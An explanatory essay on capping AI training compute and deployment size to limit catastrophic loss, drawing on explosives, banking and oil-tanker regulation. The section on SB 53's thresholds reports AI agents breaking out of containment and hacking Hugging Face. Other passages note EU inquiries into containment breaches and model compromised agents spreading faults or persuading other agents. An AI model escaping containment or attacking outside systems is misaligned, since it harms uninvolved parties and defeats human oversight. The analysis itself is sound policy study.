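# Limiting the size of AI training runs and deployments to limit catastrophic loss

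## What a size limit is and what it is meant to do

A size limit caps how large any single unit of something may be. Regulators set such limits on the tanks inside oil tankers, explosives stores and stocks of dangerous chemicals. They assume that any unit may fail despite its owner's precautions. The limit leaves the chance of failure roughly unchanged but reduces the amount that can leak or explode. Several proposals would apply the same idea to artificial intelligence by capping either the computation used to train one AI system or the scale at which one system runs. The question for all of them is whether keeping each system small would also keep the worst failure small.

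The answer depends partly on what "small" means. A tank has one size, its volume, but an AI system has several, and one of them can be large while another is tiny.

### Training runs, weights, copies and deployments

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, in a fixed arrangement. A developer starts with weights that do nothing useful, feeds the model a great deal of data, and has a computer adjust the weights step by step to improve the model's outputs. This whole process is a training run, and its product is essentially a file of weights.

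A model's weights are stored in files, which are easy to copy. A copy of a model is the same set of weights loaded onto chips and ready to respond. Running it is called inference, and deployment means making the model available for use. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, describes how each piece of generated text draws on its own copy of the model, possibly on separate hardware, and how one model may serve hundreds of millions of people. A single training run can therefore produce a model that is run as any number of copies.

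Deployment scale therefore needs its own definition, one that covers how many copies of a model run at once, how fast they run, how many users they serve and what permissions they have. Permissions matter because they help determine a system's reach, meaning the systems, accounts and people it can affect. One copy with the administrator password to a hospital network could do harm that a thousand copies confined to a chat window could not.

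Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, operations per second, which measures the speed of a chip or the inference rate of a running system. The same article compares compute to the distance a car has travelled; in that comparison, FLOP/s is the car's speed.

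The amounts of computation named in AI law are easier to picture as running time on a single chip. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a figure of about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP per week for one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, at its rated speed. At that pace, the chip would need about a century to perform 10^24 FLOP, a thousand years for 10^25 and ten thousand years for 10^26. Developers shorten the time by running many chips in parallel. A hundred thousand A100s would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 37 days at full speed, and would take longer in practice because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

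Sources differ on what to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main run, because in 2024 later adjustments usually added about 1% to the total and developers repeat them many times. California's law counts the original run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Under a reporting rule, the difference mostly affects record-keeping. It would matter more under a hard ceiling, because developers would have a reason to move work into stages that aren't counted.

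### Limits, thresholds and pauses

Four kinds of rule are often called a "cap" or a "limit", and they do different things. Suppose a harbour authority worries about fire at a fuel depot.

The authority could forbid any tank of more than 10,000 tonnes. This is a size limit, and it would still let the owner build a hundred tanks. An aggregate limit would instead forbid the depot to hold more than 100,000 tonnes in total, but the owner could put the whole amount in one tank. A threshold is a size above which extra duties apply. For example, the authority could require foam sprinklers and a yearly inspection for every tank above 10,000 tonnes without banning larger tanks. A pause would forbid anyone to build a new tank until next summer, but it would leave the largest existing tank as it is and set no maximum for tanks built afterwards.

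The two best-known compute figures in AI law, 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 in California, are both thresholds.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and it then classes the model as one with systemic risk. This threshold remained in the Act after a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, according to the text of 27 July 2026 in the European Commission's *Article 51*. The model's provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*.

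Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission could evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million from 2 August 2026, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. By late November it had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models breached containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Act sets no maximum model size, so none of this depends on a model exceeding one.

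Article 51 provides for the Commission to amend the EU threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 operations. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models exceeded this threshold. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. Only those that also had more than $500 million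 in revenue the year before must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their own internal use. Penalties run to $1 million per violation (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). The Act does not limit the size of training runs, so a developer that complies may train a model with 10^27 or 10^28 operations.

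California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) classes all three states' laws as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Lawmakers chose thresholds based on training compute because it is easy to calculate, developers can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it. Heim and Koessler consider it only a crude guide to what a model can do and a cruder one to the harm it might cause. They conclude that it should serve as an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer examination, and that this examination should then generally determine which safeguards a model needs. A size limit would use the same crude measure to rule models out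 without examining them, so its supporters need a stronger case than supporters of a threshold do.

California may go further. In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (November 2026), the Governor of California backed recommendations to let the state order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. These are proposals for future bills, which legislators can introduce once they return on 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The shutdown power would stop a system that had already gone wrong. The cap would restrict one use of AI, and would be a size limit only if legislators wrote it as a maximum amount of compute per project.

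A slowdown limits how fast the largest AI systems grow, but not how large they can eventually become. It can allow time for research or for better defences. Some industry and political leaders have called for one. In September 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Amodei wanted outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety. Days later, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, called for "pacing" frontier models, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

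### The worst loss and the expected loss

Whether a size limit is worth having depends on which loss it is meant to reduce. Here, a single failure means one fault or accident together with everything that fails because of it. The worst-case loss is the largest loss that a single failure can cause. The expected loss is the sum of the possible losses, each weighted by its probability, which is roughly an owner's average yearly loss over a very long time.

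The expected loss and the largest loss from a single event can move in opposite directions. Suppose one large store has a 1% chance each year of a fire that destroys goods worth $1,000 million. Its expected loss is $10 million a year. If the goods are instead divided equally among ten smaller stores that are less well run, each might have a 2% chance of burning down each year. The expected loss then doubles to $20 million a year, but the most that a fire at one store can destroy falls from $1,000 million to $100 million.

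Someone who cares only about the average should refuse this trade. Others should accept it because some losses are irrecoverable, meaning so large that those who suffer them cannot restore what they had. If the owner has $300 million in reserve, the business would survive a fire at one of the ten stores but not a fire at the single large store. Households insure their homes for the same reason. Premiums exceed payouts on average, or the insurer would go broke, but people pay them because they can afford the premium and could not replace the house. The reason is stronger when a whole society is at risk, because a ruined world would have no outside help to rebuild, as a ruined city does.

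The case for a size limit is strongest when some losses would be irrecoverable and the limit keeps a single failure small enough to recover from. If people could recover from every loss they might face, the ten stores would cost an extra $10 million a year and provide little benefit.

SB 53 draws a similar line by defining catastrophic risk in terms of the harm from "a single incident": death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Ten separate incidents with ten deaths each would fall outside the definition, although they would kill more people in total than one incident with 51 deaths, which would fall inside it. California could easily recover from a $1 billion loss, so the statute's threshold is much lower than the one in the worst-case argument, though both concern the size of a single loss.

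A failure in 2026 showed how hard it is to place such lines. OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported the state's position that the episode did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Under the statute, loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident when it causes death or bodily injury, and a break-in at another company may cause neither. The episode also shows why damage to other people's systems has to count as part of a single failure. When a tank bursts, the oil that spills comes from that tank, but here the harm fell on a company that had no part in running the agents.

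### The argument in three premises

The case for size limits rests on three claims:

1. Damage grows with the size of the unit that fails.
2. The limit holds down the size that determines the damage.
3. Separate units fail separately.

If all three claims are true, a low enough size limit keeps the worst-case loss low. That conclusion no longer follows if any one of them is false, so each needs its own test against the record of ships and chemical plants and against what researchers have measured about AI.

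A tank cannot spill more oil than it holds, but the link between size and damage is indirect for AI. Heim and Koessler argue that more training compute tends to produce a more capable model, which people use more widely and rely on more heavily, so more is at stake when it fails. The EU's definition of systemic risk, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* reproduces, similarly refers to a model's "reach" and to harm that can spread at scale. But Heim and Koessler also accept that some models with little training compute could pose significant risks. SB 53 includes a similar finding by California's legislature that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

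A size limit assumes that capping the measured quantity also caps the possible damage. This is trivially true of oil, because inspectors measure tonnes and tonnes are what spill. With AI, inspectors would count FLOP, but the damage depends on what the model can do and what it can reach. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a model trained at a fixed ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would match one that had needed 16 times as much under the old methods. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that further improvements made after the main training run can be worth 5 to 20 times the training compute. A ceiling on training also doesn't limit the scale of deployment, and running a widely used model over its lifetime can take several orders of magnitude more computation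 than training it.

The example of the ten stores assumes that they are separate. If they stood wall to wall, one fire could destroy them all, and the worst-case loss would again be $1,000 million. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several units fail at once because of something they share. Copies of one model share every weight, so an input that makes one copy misbehave may well do the same to the rest. Models from different developers share less, though they may still depend on the same training data, software or few cloud providers. Anyone who drafts a size limit for AI has to decide early whether ten thousand copies of a model count as ten thousand small units or one large one.

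## The arithmetic of replacing one large unit with many small ones

How much a size limit reduces harm depends on how quickly damage grows with the size of the unit that fails. The example of the ten stores assumed that damage is proportional to size, so a store with a tenth of the goods loses a tenth as much in a fire. Damage from other hazards scales differently, and for some of them many small units do more total harm than one large unit.

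### The damage exponent

Suppose a unit of size s causes damage k·s^a when it fails, where the constant k converts size into damage, for example tonnes into dollars, and a is the damage exponent. Doubling the size doubles the damage if a is 1 and quadruples it if a is 2. If a is 0, size makes no difference to the damage.

Now divide a total size S equally among n units, each with a probability p of failing in any year. Each unit has size S/n, so the worst loss from one unit is

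k(S/n)^a.

The expected loss per year is that damage multiplied by the probability of failure and by the number of units:

n × p × k(S/n)^a = p·k·S^a·n^(1−a).

A single undivided unit would have a worst loss of k·S^a and an expected loss of p·k·S^a. Splitting it therefore divides the worst single loss by n^a and multiplies the expected loss by n^(1−a). If a is above 1, the power 1−a is negative and the expected loss falls. At exactly 1 it stays the same, and below 1 it rises. Splitting one unit into eight gives these results, compared with the undivided unit:

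| Damage exponent | Worst loss from one unit | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/64 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 1/8 | unchanged |
| 2/3 | 1/4 | doubled |
| 0 | unchanged | eight times as large |

A regulator who knew that *a* was above 1 would have an easy decision, because a size limit would then reduce both kinds of loss. In *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (2012), Taleb and Douady give a reason to expect *a* to be above 1, which is that a large stone hurts more than the same weight in pebbles. They add that if harm were proportional to the height of a jump, people would already have died from the accumulated effect of small jumps. Thirty feet is about 9,000 millimetres, so 9,000 one-millimetre jumps would then do as much harm as one thirty-foot jump.

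That argument is persuasive for the harm one blow does to one body, but a size limit usually applies to a source of harm, such as a tank or a bomb store, whose effects spread over many victims. The exponent for a source can easily be below 1, because much of the extra force of a large explosion hits ground that a smaller one would have wrecked anyway.

### When the chance of failure depends on size

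The formulas so far give every unit the same chance of failing, whatever its size. Suppose instead that the yearly probability is c·s^b, where c is a constant. A positive b means that large units fail more often, and a negative b means that they fail less often. The expected loss becomes

c·k·S^(a+b)·n^(1−a−b),

so the break-even point moves from a = 1 to a + b = 1. The worst loss from one unit is still k(S/n)^a, since it doesn't depend on how likely the failure is.

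For the ten stores, b was about −0.3, because each was twice as likely to burn down as the single large store. With a at 1, a + b was about 0.7, so splitting the large store into ten multiplied the expected loss by 10^0.3, or about 2.

*Big is Fragile* (2016) argues the opposite, that larger systems break under stresses that are smaller in proportion to their size. It cites Taleb's claim that an elephant tends to have a lower breaking point, relative to its size, than a small animal. If the same is true of ships and data centres, b would be positive, and splitting could lower the expected loss even where a is somewhat below 1.

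A large unit that is weaker for its size than a small one may still fail less often, because it can be stronger in absolute terms. Some stresses grow with the unit, as when an elephant falls and has to bear its own weight, while others, such as the impact of a hailstone, are the same for units of any size. Such a large unit will fail more often from the first kind of stress and less often from the second. The sign of b therefore depends on which kind causes most of the failures. It can also depend on maintenance, since an owner may spend more on looking after one large unit than on any one of ten small ones.

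### Explosives and the cube-root law

Explosives are the best case for checking the formulas because the physics fixes the exponent. According to Hopkinson's scaling law, as set out in *Air-Blast Characteristics*, two charges of the same shape and composition but different weights produce the same blast intensity at distances proportional to the cube roots of their weights. A blast spreads through a volume, which grows as the cube of distance, so eight times the explosive produces the same intensity only twice as far away.

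The area within that distance grows as the square of the distance, and so as the weight to the power 2/3. If damage is proportional to area, a is 2/3. If eight charges, each an eighth of the weight, replace one large charge, each will devastate a circle with half the radius and a quarter of the area. If all eight exploded far enough apart that the circles didn't overlap, they would devastate twice the area that the large charge would. If each is as likely to explode as the large one was, the expected area of devastation also doubles.

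Splitting would look like a poor bargain if houses stood evenly across the landscape. Regulators avoid most of this problem by keeping houses away from the explosives, at a distance that depends on the quantity. The US Department of Defense's *Defense Explosives Safety Regulation 6055.09* (2025) uses the formula

D = K × W^(1/3),

where D is the distance in feet, W is the weight of explosive in pounds, and K depends on how much risk the rule accepts for whatever stands at that distance. For inhabited buildings K is 40 when the store holds less than 100,000 pounds. A blast there would still break most small windows facing it and practically all the larger ones. For a neighbouring explosives store behind a protective barrier, K is only 6, and the blast pressure is more than twenty times as high.

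The civilian rules follow the same law. Under the *Table of distances for storage of explosive materials* from ATF, the US agency that regulates civilian explosives, a store of 1,000 pounds with a barrier in front of it must be at least 400 feet from the nearest inhabited building, and one of 8,000 pounds must be at least 800 feet away. The table therefore also sets a size limit that varies from site to site. An owner whose nearest neighbour is 800 feet away may keep 8,000 pounds in one store, while an owner with half that distance may keep only an eighth as much.

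ATF's *Quantity and storage restrictions* also sets a flat limit of 300,000 pounds of explosives in any one magazine, or store, unless the agency's director approves more.

Both rules depend on what counts as a single magazine. Suppose an owner has 64,000 pounds of explosives. One magazine holding all of it, with a barrier, would have to be 1,565 feet from the nearest house. If the owner splits it among eight magazines of 8,000 pounds each, the required distance falls to 800 feet. The eight can share one site and the empty land around it if they have barriers and stand at least 72 feet apart, because only one should then explode at a time. If they stand closer, ATF treats them as one magazine holding all 64,000 pounds, and the distance goes back to 1,565 feet. According to ATF guidance, the 300,000-pound ceiling also applies to a group that counts as one magazine.

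The military rules also specify how far apart in time two explosions must be to count as separate. If two neighbouring stacks of 8,000 pounds explode within 80 milliseconds of each other, their blast waves merge before reaching a target at the side, producing the blast of a single 16,000-pound charge. Barriers between stacks count only if they follow an approved design or test data support them. Otherwise the owner must add all the stacks together, so splitting helps only if the owner can show that the parts will fail separately.

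The exponent can differ between hazards. Explosions throw fragments and debris as well as producing a blast. For ordinary above-ground stores holding between about 500 and 30,000 pounds of explosives, the Department of Defense sets a default distance of 1,250 feet from inhabited buildings because of the fragments. This distance doesn't change with quantity within that range, so the exponent is in effect 0. A military store of 64,000 pounds needs 1,600 feet under the blast formula. Splitting it equally among eight separate sites would reduce the distance to 1,250 feet, rather than the 800 feet given by the blast formula. Each site would then need 61% of the original area, and the eight together would need nearly five times the original area.

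### Failures that units share

The formulas for the worst loss assume that one unit fails at a time, but a shared cause can make several fail together. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain that these failures matter because they can defeat redundancy, the practice of installing spare units in case one breaks. The nuclear industry led the work on them, beginning with a US reactor safety study in 1975. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that when it assesses a defect in one component, a substantial part of the risk often comes from the increased chance that the backups have the same defect.

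The simplest calculation uses the beta-factor model, which divides each unit's failures into those that affect the unit alone and a fraction, beta, that come from a shared cause. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a manual page for reliability software, adds the assumption that every unit in the group fails whenever the shared cause occurs. Real shared causes often disable only some of the units. For example, a contaminated batch of fuel might stop six generators out of ten.

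Suppose ten small units replace one large one, and every unit, large or small, has a 1% chance of failing each year. Suppose also that beta, the fraction of that chance due to a shared cause, is a tenth. Each small unit then has a 0.9% chance a year of failing on its own, and there is a 0.1% chance a year that a shared cause destroys all ten. Assume that damage is proportional to size and that losing everything counts as a loss of 100.

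The large unit has an expected loss of 1 a year. The ten small ones have an expected loss of 10 units × 0.9% × 10 = 0.9 from separate failures and 0.1% × 100 = 0.1 from the shared cause, for the same total of 1. With the small units, some loss occurs in nearly 9% of years instead of 1%, but it is usually 10 rather than 100.

The probability of losing everything has fallen from 1% to 0.1% a year, or from 63% to about 10% over a century. This is a large improvement, but the worst case is still a loss of 100. If the ten units had been independent, the probability of all of them failing in the same year would have been one in 10^20, which is too low to need planning for.

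When the exponent a is not 1, splitting one large unit into n small ones changes the worst-case loss. If all n units fail together, the loss is n·k(S/n)^a, or k·S^a·n^(1−a), which grows with n when a is below 1. For example, the area an explosion devastates scales with an exponent of 2/3, so if a saboteur detonates eight scattered explosives stores on the same night, they devastate twice the area that one large store would have. An exponent above 1 makes the worst case smaller. If a is 2, losing all of ten small units does a tenth of the damage of losing the single large one.

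Precautions can create a shared cause of failure. *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020) describes how this happens among banks. A bank that spreads its money over many kinds of asset is less likely to fail, but when every bank does so, their holdings become more alike, and the probability that they all fail together can go up. Ten small units that follow the same best practice may likewise be safer individually but more likely to all fail together.

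### From an irrecoverable loss to a size limit

A regulator can run the damage formula backwards to find the limit. If L is the largest loss from which the victims can recover, a single failure stays within it as long as k·s^a is no more than L. The largest permissible unit is therefore

s = (L/k)^(1/a).

If a is 1, halving the tolerable loss halves the permitted size. If a is 2/3, as it is for blast area, halving the tolerable loss cuts the permitted size to about 35% of what it was. As a approaches 0, the formula stops being useful because making the units smaller hardly reduces the damage.

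Some things cannot recover from harm above a certain level. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) uses the example of a coffee cup on a table. Millions of earthquakes happen every year and at most make the cup wobble, but one large earthquake would break it. If each tremor damaged the cup slightly, it would have broken long ago. Harms below the breaking point don't add up, as long as there is time to recover between them.

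That condition affects where to put the limit. With $300 million in reserve, the owner of the ten stores could keep up to that much stock in any one store, so four stores of $250 million each would satisfy the rule. But one fire would leave only $50 million in reserve, and a second in the same year would ruin the business. With ten stores, the reserve would cover three fires in a year.

The table below uses the earlier assumption about how the chance of fire rises as stores get smaller. Ruin means losing more than $300 million in one year. The last column assumes that a tenth of each store's fires come from a cause that destroys every store, such as a faulty heater that the owner installed in all of them.

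| Number of stores | Expected loss per year | Chance of ruin, all fires separate | Chance of ruin, a tenth of fires shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | 1% | 1% |
| 4 | $15 million | 0.14% | 0.26% |
| 10 | $20 million | 0.003% | 0.20% |

If the fires are independent, going from four stores to ten cuts the chance of ruin by a factor of more than forty, which may well be worth an extra $5 million a year. With the faulty heater, the same change lowers the chance only from 0.26% to 0.20%, so the owner would do better to stop at four and buy different heaters.

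Banks already operate under a limit of this kind. The Bank for International Settlements' *Supervisory framework for measuring and controlling large exposures* caps what a bank may have at stake with any one counterparty, such as a borrower or another bank, at 25% of the bank's Tier 1 capital, its main cushion against losses. The Basel Committee's *Large exposures*, the current standard, says the limit is meant to keep the largest loss from a sudden failure below the level that would endanger the bank's solvency. A bank that lost everything it had at stake with one counterparty at the 25% limit would still have three quarters of its Tier 1 capital.

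The limit counts counterparties as one if they depend on each other and would probably fail together, much as the explosives rules count magazines that stand too close together as one. BIS explains that banks need this limit on top of ordinary capital requirements because those requirements implicitly assume a portfolio divided so finely that no single borrower matters. Banks have failed because their portfolios were far more concentrated than that.

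### Shared exposure and cascades among AI agents

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) applies similar mathematics to AI agents, which take actions such as moving money or changing records. Nagaraj and Lee work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the paper gives only their own views. They consider a fleet of agents that all run on one foundation model, a general-purpose model that developers use to build many products.

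Each agent in their model suffers some harm from its own accidents, which are independent of everyone else's. A shared shock, such as a bad update to the AI model, also harms the whole fleet at once. They measure the average harm per agent and judge risk by expected shortfall, the average outcome in the worst few per cent of cases. This is a useful measure between the expected loss, which can hide a rare disaster, and the worst case, which doesn't reflect how rare that disaster is.

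Their first theorem gives the expected shortfall of a very large fleet. If the shared shock has probability p and does harm M to the average agent, if separate accidents do average harm m, and if the measure covers the worst fraction w of cases (with p no larger than w), the result is

M·p/w + m.

In their numerical example, M is 1, p is 3%, m is 0.15 and w is 5%. Out of every hundred cases, the shock occurs in three of the worst five, so it adds 0.6 to m, for a total of 0.75. The ordinary expected loss is 0.18. The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula, so adding more can't reduce the total below 0.75. A simulation with up to 2,048 agents settled at 0.752. With the shared shock removed, the figure fell towards 0.15 as the fleet grew, because the separate accidents averaged out.

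Both the floor and the total loss of the ten units follow directly from assuming a shock that reaches everyone. Nagaraj and Lee describe all their parameters as illustrative and have not fitted them to any real deployment. The theorem shows that more copies of one model cannot dilute a fault in that model, but not how likely or how bad such a fault is.

They conclude that regulators should limit shared dependence on any single foundation model. Extending their example gives an estimate of how much that would help. If half the fleet ran on a second model, with its own independent 3% chance of a shock, the expected shortfall would fall from 0.75 to about 0.66, because shocks would be half as large but nearly twice as frequent. With ten independent models, it would be about 0.32. Limiting the size of each deployment would leave the expected shortfall at 0.75 if every deployment still used the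 same model.

Their second theorem concerns faults that start in one agent and spread. Agents have connections, such as shared tools or passwords, and a compromised agent passes the problem along each connection with some probability. The average number of connections multiplied by that probability gives the branching ratio, r, roughly the number of further agents that each compromised agent affects. If r is below 1, the outbreak dies out after a few agents, however large the fleet. If r is above 1, it may instead reach a fixed share F of the whole fleet, where F solves

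F = 1 − e^(−rF).

At r = 2, F is about 80%. Dividing the fleet into isolated segments reduces the largest outbreak from one starting point to 40% of the fleet with two segments, 20% with four and 5% with sixteen. The expected loss falls in the same proportion, even though damage is only proportional to size, because a larger segment is also more likely to contain the agent where the trouble starts. Both a and b are 1 here, so a + b is 2 and splitting lowers the expected loss.

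The protection holds for an accident that begins in one place, but Nagaraj and Lee point out that an attacker who can plant the fault in every segment restores the full 80%.

Agents that can write to each other need a second set of barriers, because a compromised agent may be able to persuade another to take a harmful action without breaking into anything. In one example, technical connections alone give a branching ratio of 0.8, so no large outbreak can occur. Messages add 0.4, bringing the total to 1.2, and an outbreak can then reach 31% of the fleet. This assumes that an agent persuaded to take a harmful action can then spread the problem by both routes. If it can only pass on the message, the two figures can't be added, and the same fleet would stay below the threshold for a large outbreak.

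Another way to stop a cascade is to limit how much harm a failing unit can pass to each of its neighbours. *How Damage Diversification Can Reduce Systemic Risk* (2015) finds that this greatly reduces the risk to the whole network, because the failure of a highly connected unit does less harm to the rest. However, the limit also makes highly connected units more likely to fail, so their owners might well oppose it even though it would make everyone else safer.

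## Oil tankers: limits on tanks and limits on ships

Regulators have tried two kinds of size limit on oil tankers. International rules limit the size of the tanks inside each ship but not the size of the ship. In 1975, the US state of Washington instead limited the size of ships that could enter one stretch of its waters. Both rules were meant to make the worst spill smaller, but they were designed for different kinds of accident.

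### The Torrey Canyon and the 1971 resolution

In March 1967 the supertanker Torrey Canyon ran onto a reef off the south-west coast of England and lost its cargo of about 120,000 tons of crude oil. The US Congress and Washington State tightened their tanker laws after the wreck, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *US v Locke*. Other governments responded through the United Nations shipping agency, the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization (IMCO), now the International Maritime Organization.

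In IMCO's *Resolution A.246(VII)* (1971), the member governments conceded that IMCO's existing measures to prevent collisions and strandings could not prevent every accident. They also recognised that building large tankers without controlling the size or arrangement of the cargo tanks created the possibility, "in the event of a single accident, of serious environmental pollution".

The governments could have limited the size of ships, but shipowners had already committed to large ones. By 1975 the world had 623 supertankers (tankers above 100,000 tons), and shipyards were building about as many again, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Oil Transportation by Tankers* (1975), a report to Congress. These ships made up more than half of the world's tanker tonnage. The resolution limited how much oil could escape through one hole, not the size of the ships. Its figures then became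 part of MARPOL, the 1973 convention on pollution from ships.

### How the outflow limit works

To apply the rule, a designer assumes that a collision or a stranding has made a hole in the ship. In a collision, the hole is in the side, up to 14.5 metres long and reaching up to 11.5 metres into the ship, and it runs upwards from the bottom without limit. In a stranding, the hole is in the bottom and reaches up to 6 metres into the ship. The assumed holes are smaller for smaller ships.

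The designer then tries the hole at every position along the hull, finds the one that opens the worst combination of tanks, and adds up the oil that would escape. For a collision, the designer counts all the oil in the breached side tanks and part of the oil in the centre tanks, or none of the centre tanks' oil if the side tanks are at least as wide as the hole is deep. For a stranding, the designer normally counts a third of the oil in the breached tanks, because seawater pressure from below holds much of it in. Empty ballast tanks count as zero in both cases.

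The total is the ship's hypothetical outflow. Under the MARPOL text of 1985, which an appendix to the National Research Council's *Tanker Spills* (1991) reproduces, it may not exceed the greater of

30,000 cubic metres and 400 × DW^(1/3) cubic metres,

and it may never exceed 40,000. DW is the ship's deadweight, the weight in metric tons that it can carry, and in a tanker nearly all of that is cargo.

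For a ship of 200,000 tons, the cube root is about 58.5 and the formula gives 23,400 cubic metres, which is less than 30,000, so the limit is 30,000. For a ship of 421,875 tons, the cube root is exactly 75 and the formula gives 30,000. The limit rises only above this size. At 1,000,000 tons, the cube root is 100 and the limit reaches its maximum of 40,000.

| Deadweight | 400 × cube root | Permitted outflow | Outflow as a share of deadweight |
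|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 tons | 23,400 m³ | 30,000 m³ | 13% |
| 421,875 tons | 30,000 m³ | 30,000 m³ | 6% |
| 1,000,000 tons | 40,000 m³ | 40,000 m³ | 3% |

The rule therefore allows a ship five times as large to release only a third more oil. No shipyard has built a million-ton tanker, and the limit for the largest ships of the 1970s, at about 555,000 tons, was just under 33,000 cubic metres, so in practice every big tanker has almost the same limit. If the rule works, the damage exponent for a single hole is close to zero as ships get larger, because a designer who wants a bigger ship has to put more walls in it.

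Each tank also has its own cap. A side tank may hold at most 75% of the outflow limit, or 22,500 cubic metres for most ships, and a centre tank may hold at most 50,000 cubic metres. A centre tank can hold more than the outflow limit for the whole accident because a collision hole may not reach it and only part of its oil counts towards the outflow in a stranding.

The walls matter only if the tanks fail separately, and several MARPOL provisions are meant to ensure this. Where pipes connect cargo tanks, the owner must fit valves between the tanks and the crew must keep them closed at sea, so that a break in one tank doesn't drain its neighbours. The ship must also stay afloat after the damage, leaning no more than 25 degrees, or 30 if the edge of the deck remains above water. When checking this, the designer must treat one or more cross-walls as missing if they stand closer together than the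 length of the hole.

### What smaller tanks achieved on paper

After the Exxon Valdez spill in Alaska in 1989, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science and engineering, compared eight ways of improving on the MARPOL tanker. One was to make the tanks even smaller. Another was the double hull, which puts a second wall and an empty space between the sea and the cargo.

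The committee estimated how much oil each design would lose in an accident, relative to an ordinary MARPOL tanker. It averaged the losses from collisions and groundings, weighting collisions at 40% and groundings at 60%, with the groundings split evenly between 5 and 10 knots. The committee had to assume the even split because nobody had data on the speeds in real accidents. Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian company that inspects and certifies ships, calculated most of the figures for the simpler designs, and the committee filled the gaps with its own judgement.

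| Design | Outflow, small tanker (40,000 tons) | Outflow, very large tanker |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MARPOL tanker | 100% | 100% |
| Smaller tanks | 72% (committee judgement) | 64% |
| Double bottom | 66% | 40% |
| Double hull | 56% | 29% |
| Double sides only | 133% | 109% |

Smaller tanks cut the spill by about a third, and a double hull cut it by more, especially on a large ship. Double sides made the spill worse, which shows the risk of designs that protect against one kind of accident. Most of the accidents in the average were groundings, and a second side wall does little against a rock underneath.

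One possible reason smaller tanks don't help more is that a single hole can open two of them. Suppose the tanks stand in a single row, each 30 metres long, and a collision opens a hole 14.5 metres long at a random point. The tanks it opens will have an average combined length of 30 + 14.5 = 44.5 metres. With 15-metre tanks the average is 29.5 metres, so halving the length of the tanks reduces the average spill by only about a third.

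The worst spill from the same hole does fall by half. A hole in the worst place opens two tanks in either case, with a combined length of 60 metres before the change and 30 metres after. But if the owner shortens the tanks again, to 10 metres, the hole can open three of them, so the worst case stays at 30 metres. Once the tanks are about as short as the hole, adding more walls does little to reduce the worst spill.

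The committee also estimated that smaller tanks would have added 9% to 10% to the cost of shipping a ton of oil, and double hulls 15% to 17%. For all the oil moving through US waters, that came to $430 million a year for smaller tanks and $712 million for double hulls. The table below divides those costs by the amount of oil each design would have kept out of the sea.

| Cost per ton of oil saved | Typical year | Year with major spills |
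|---|---|---|
| Smaller tanks | $159,000–205,000 | $30,000–38,000 |
| Double hull | $134,000–216,000 | $25,000–40,000 |

Legal claims after large US spills had clustered around $28,000 per ton, though the committee thought claims from the Exxon Valdez spill might reach $90,000. By that measure, both designs would cost more than they saved in a typical year and roughly break even in a very bad one. The committee also presented the cost as something like an insurance premium. The $430 million for smaller tanks comes to less than half a cent per gallon of oil the US imports.

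All these figures are for an average accident. The committee did not analyse a worst case, which it described as the total loss of the cargo from one or more ships. It also left out explosions and structural failures, which accounted for nearly a fifth of the oil spilled in US waters, and warned that some designs might make these accidents worse. The study therefore supports smaller tanks as a way to reduce ordinary spills, but provides no evidence on the spills most relevant to preventing an irrecoverable loss.

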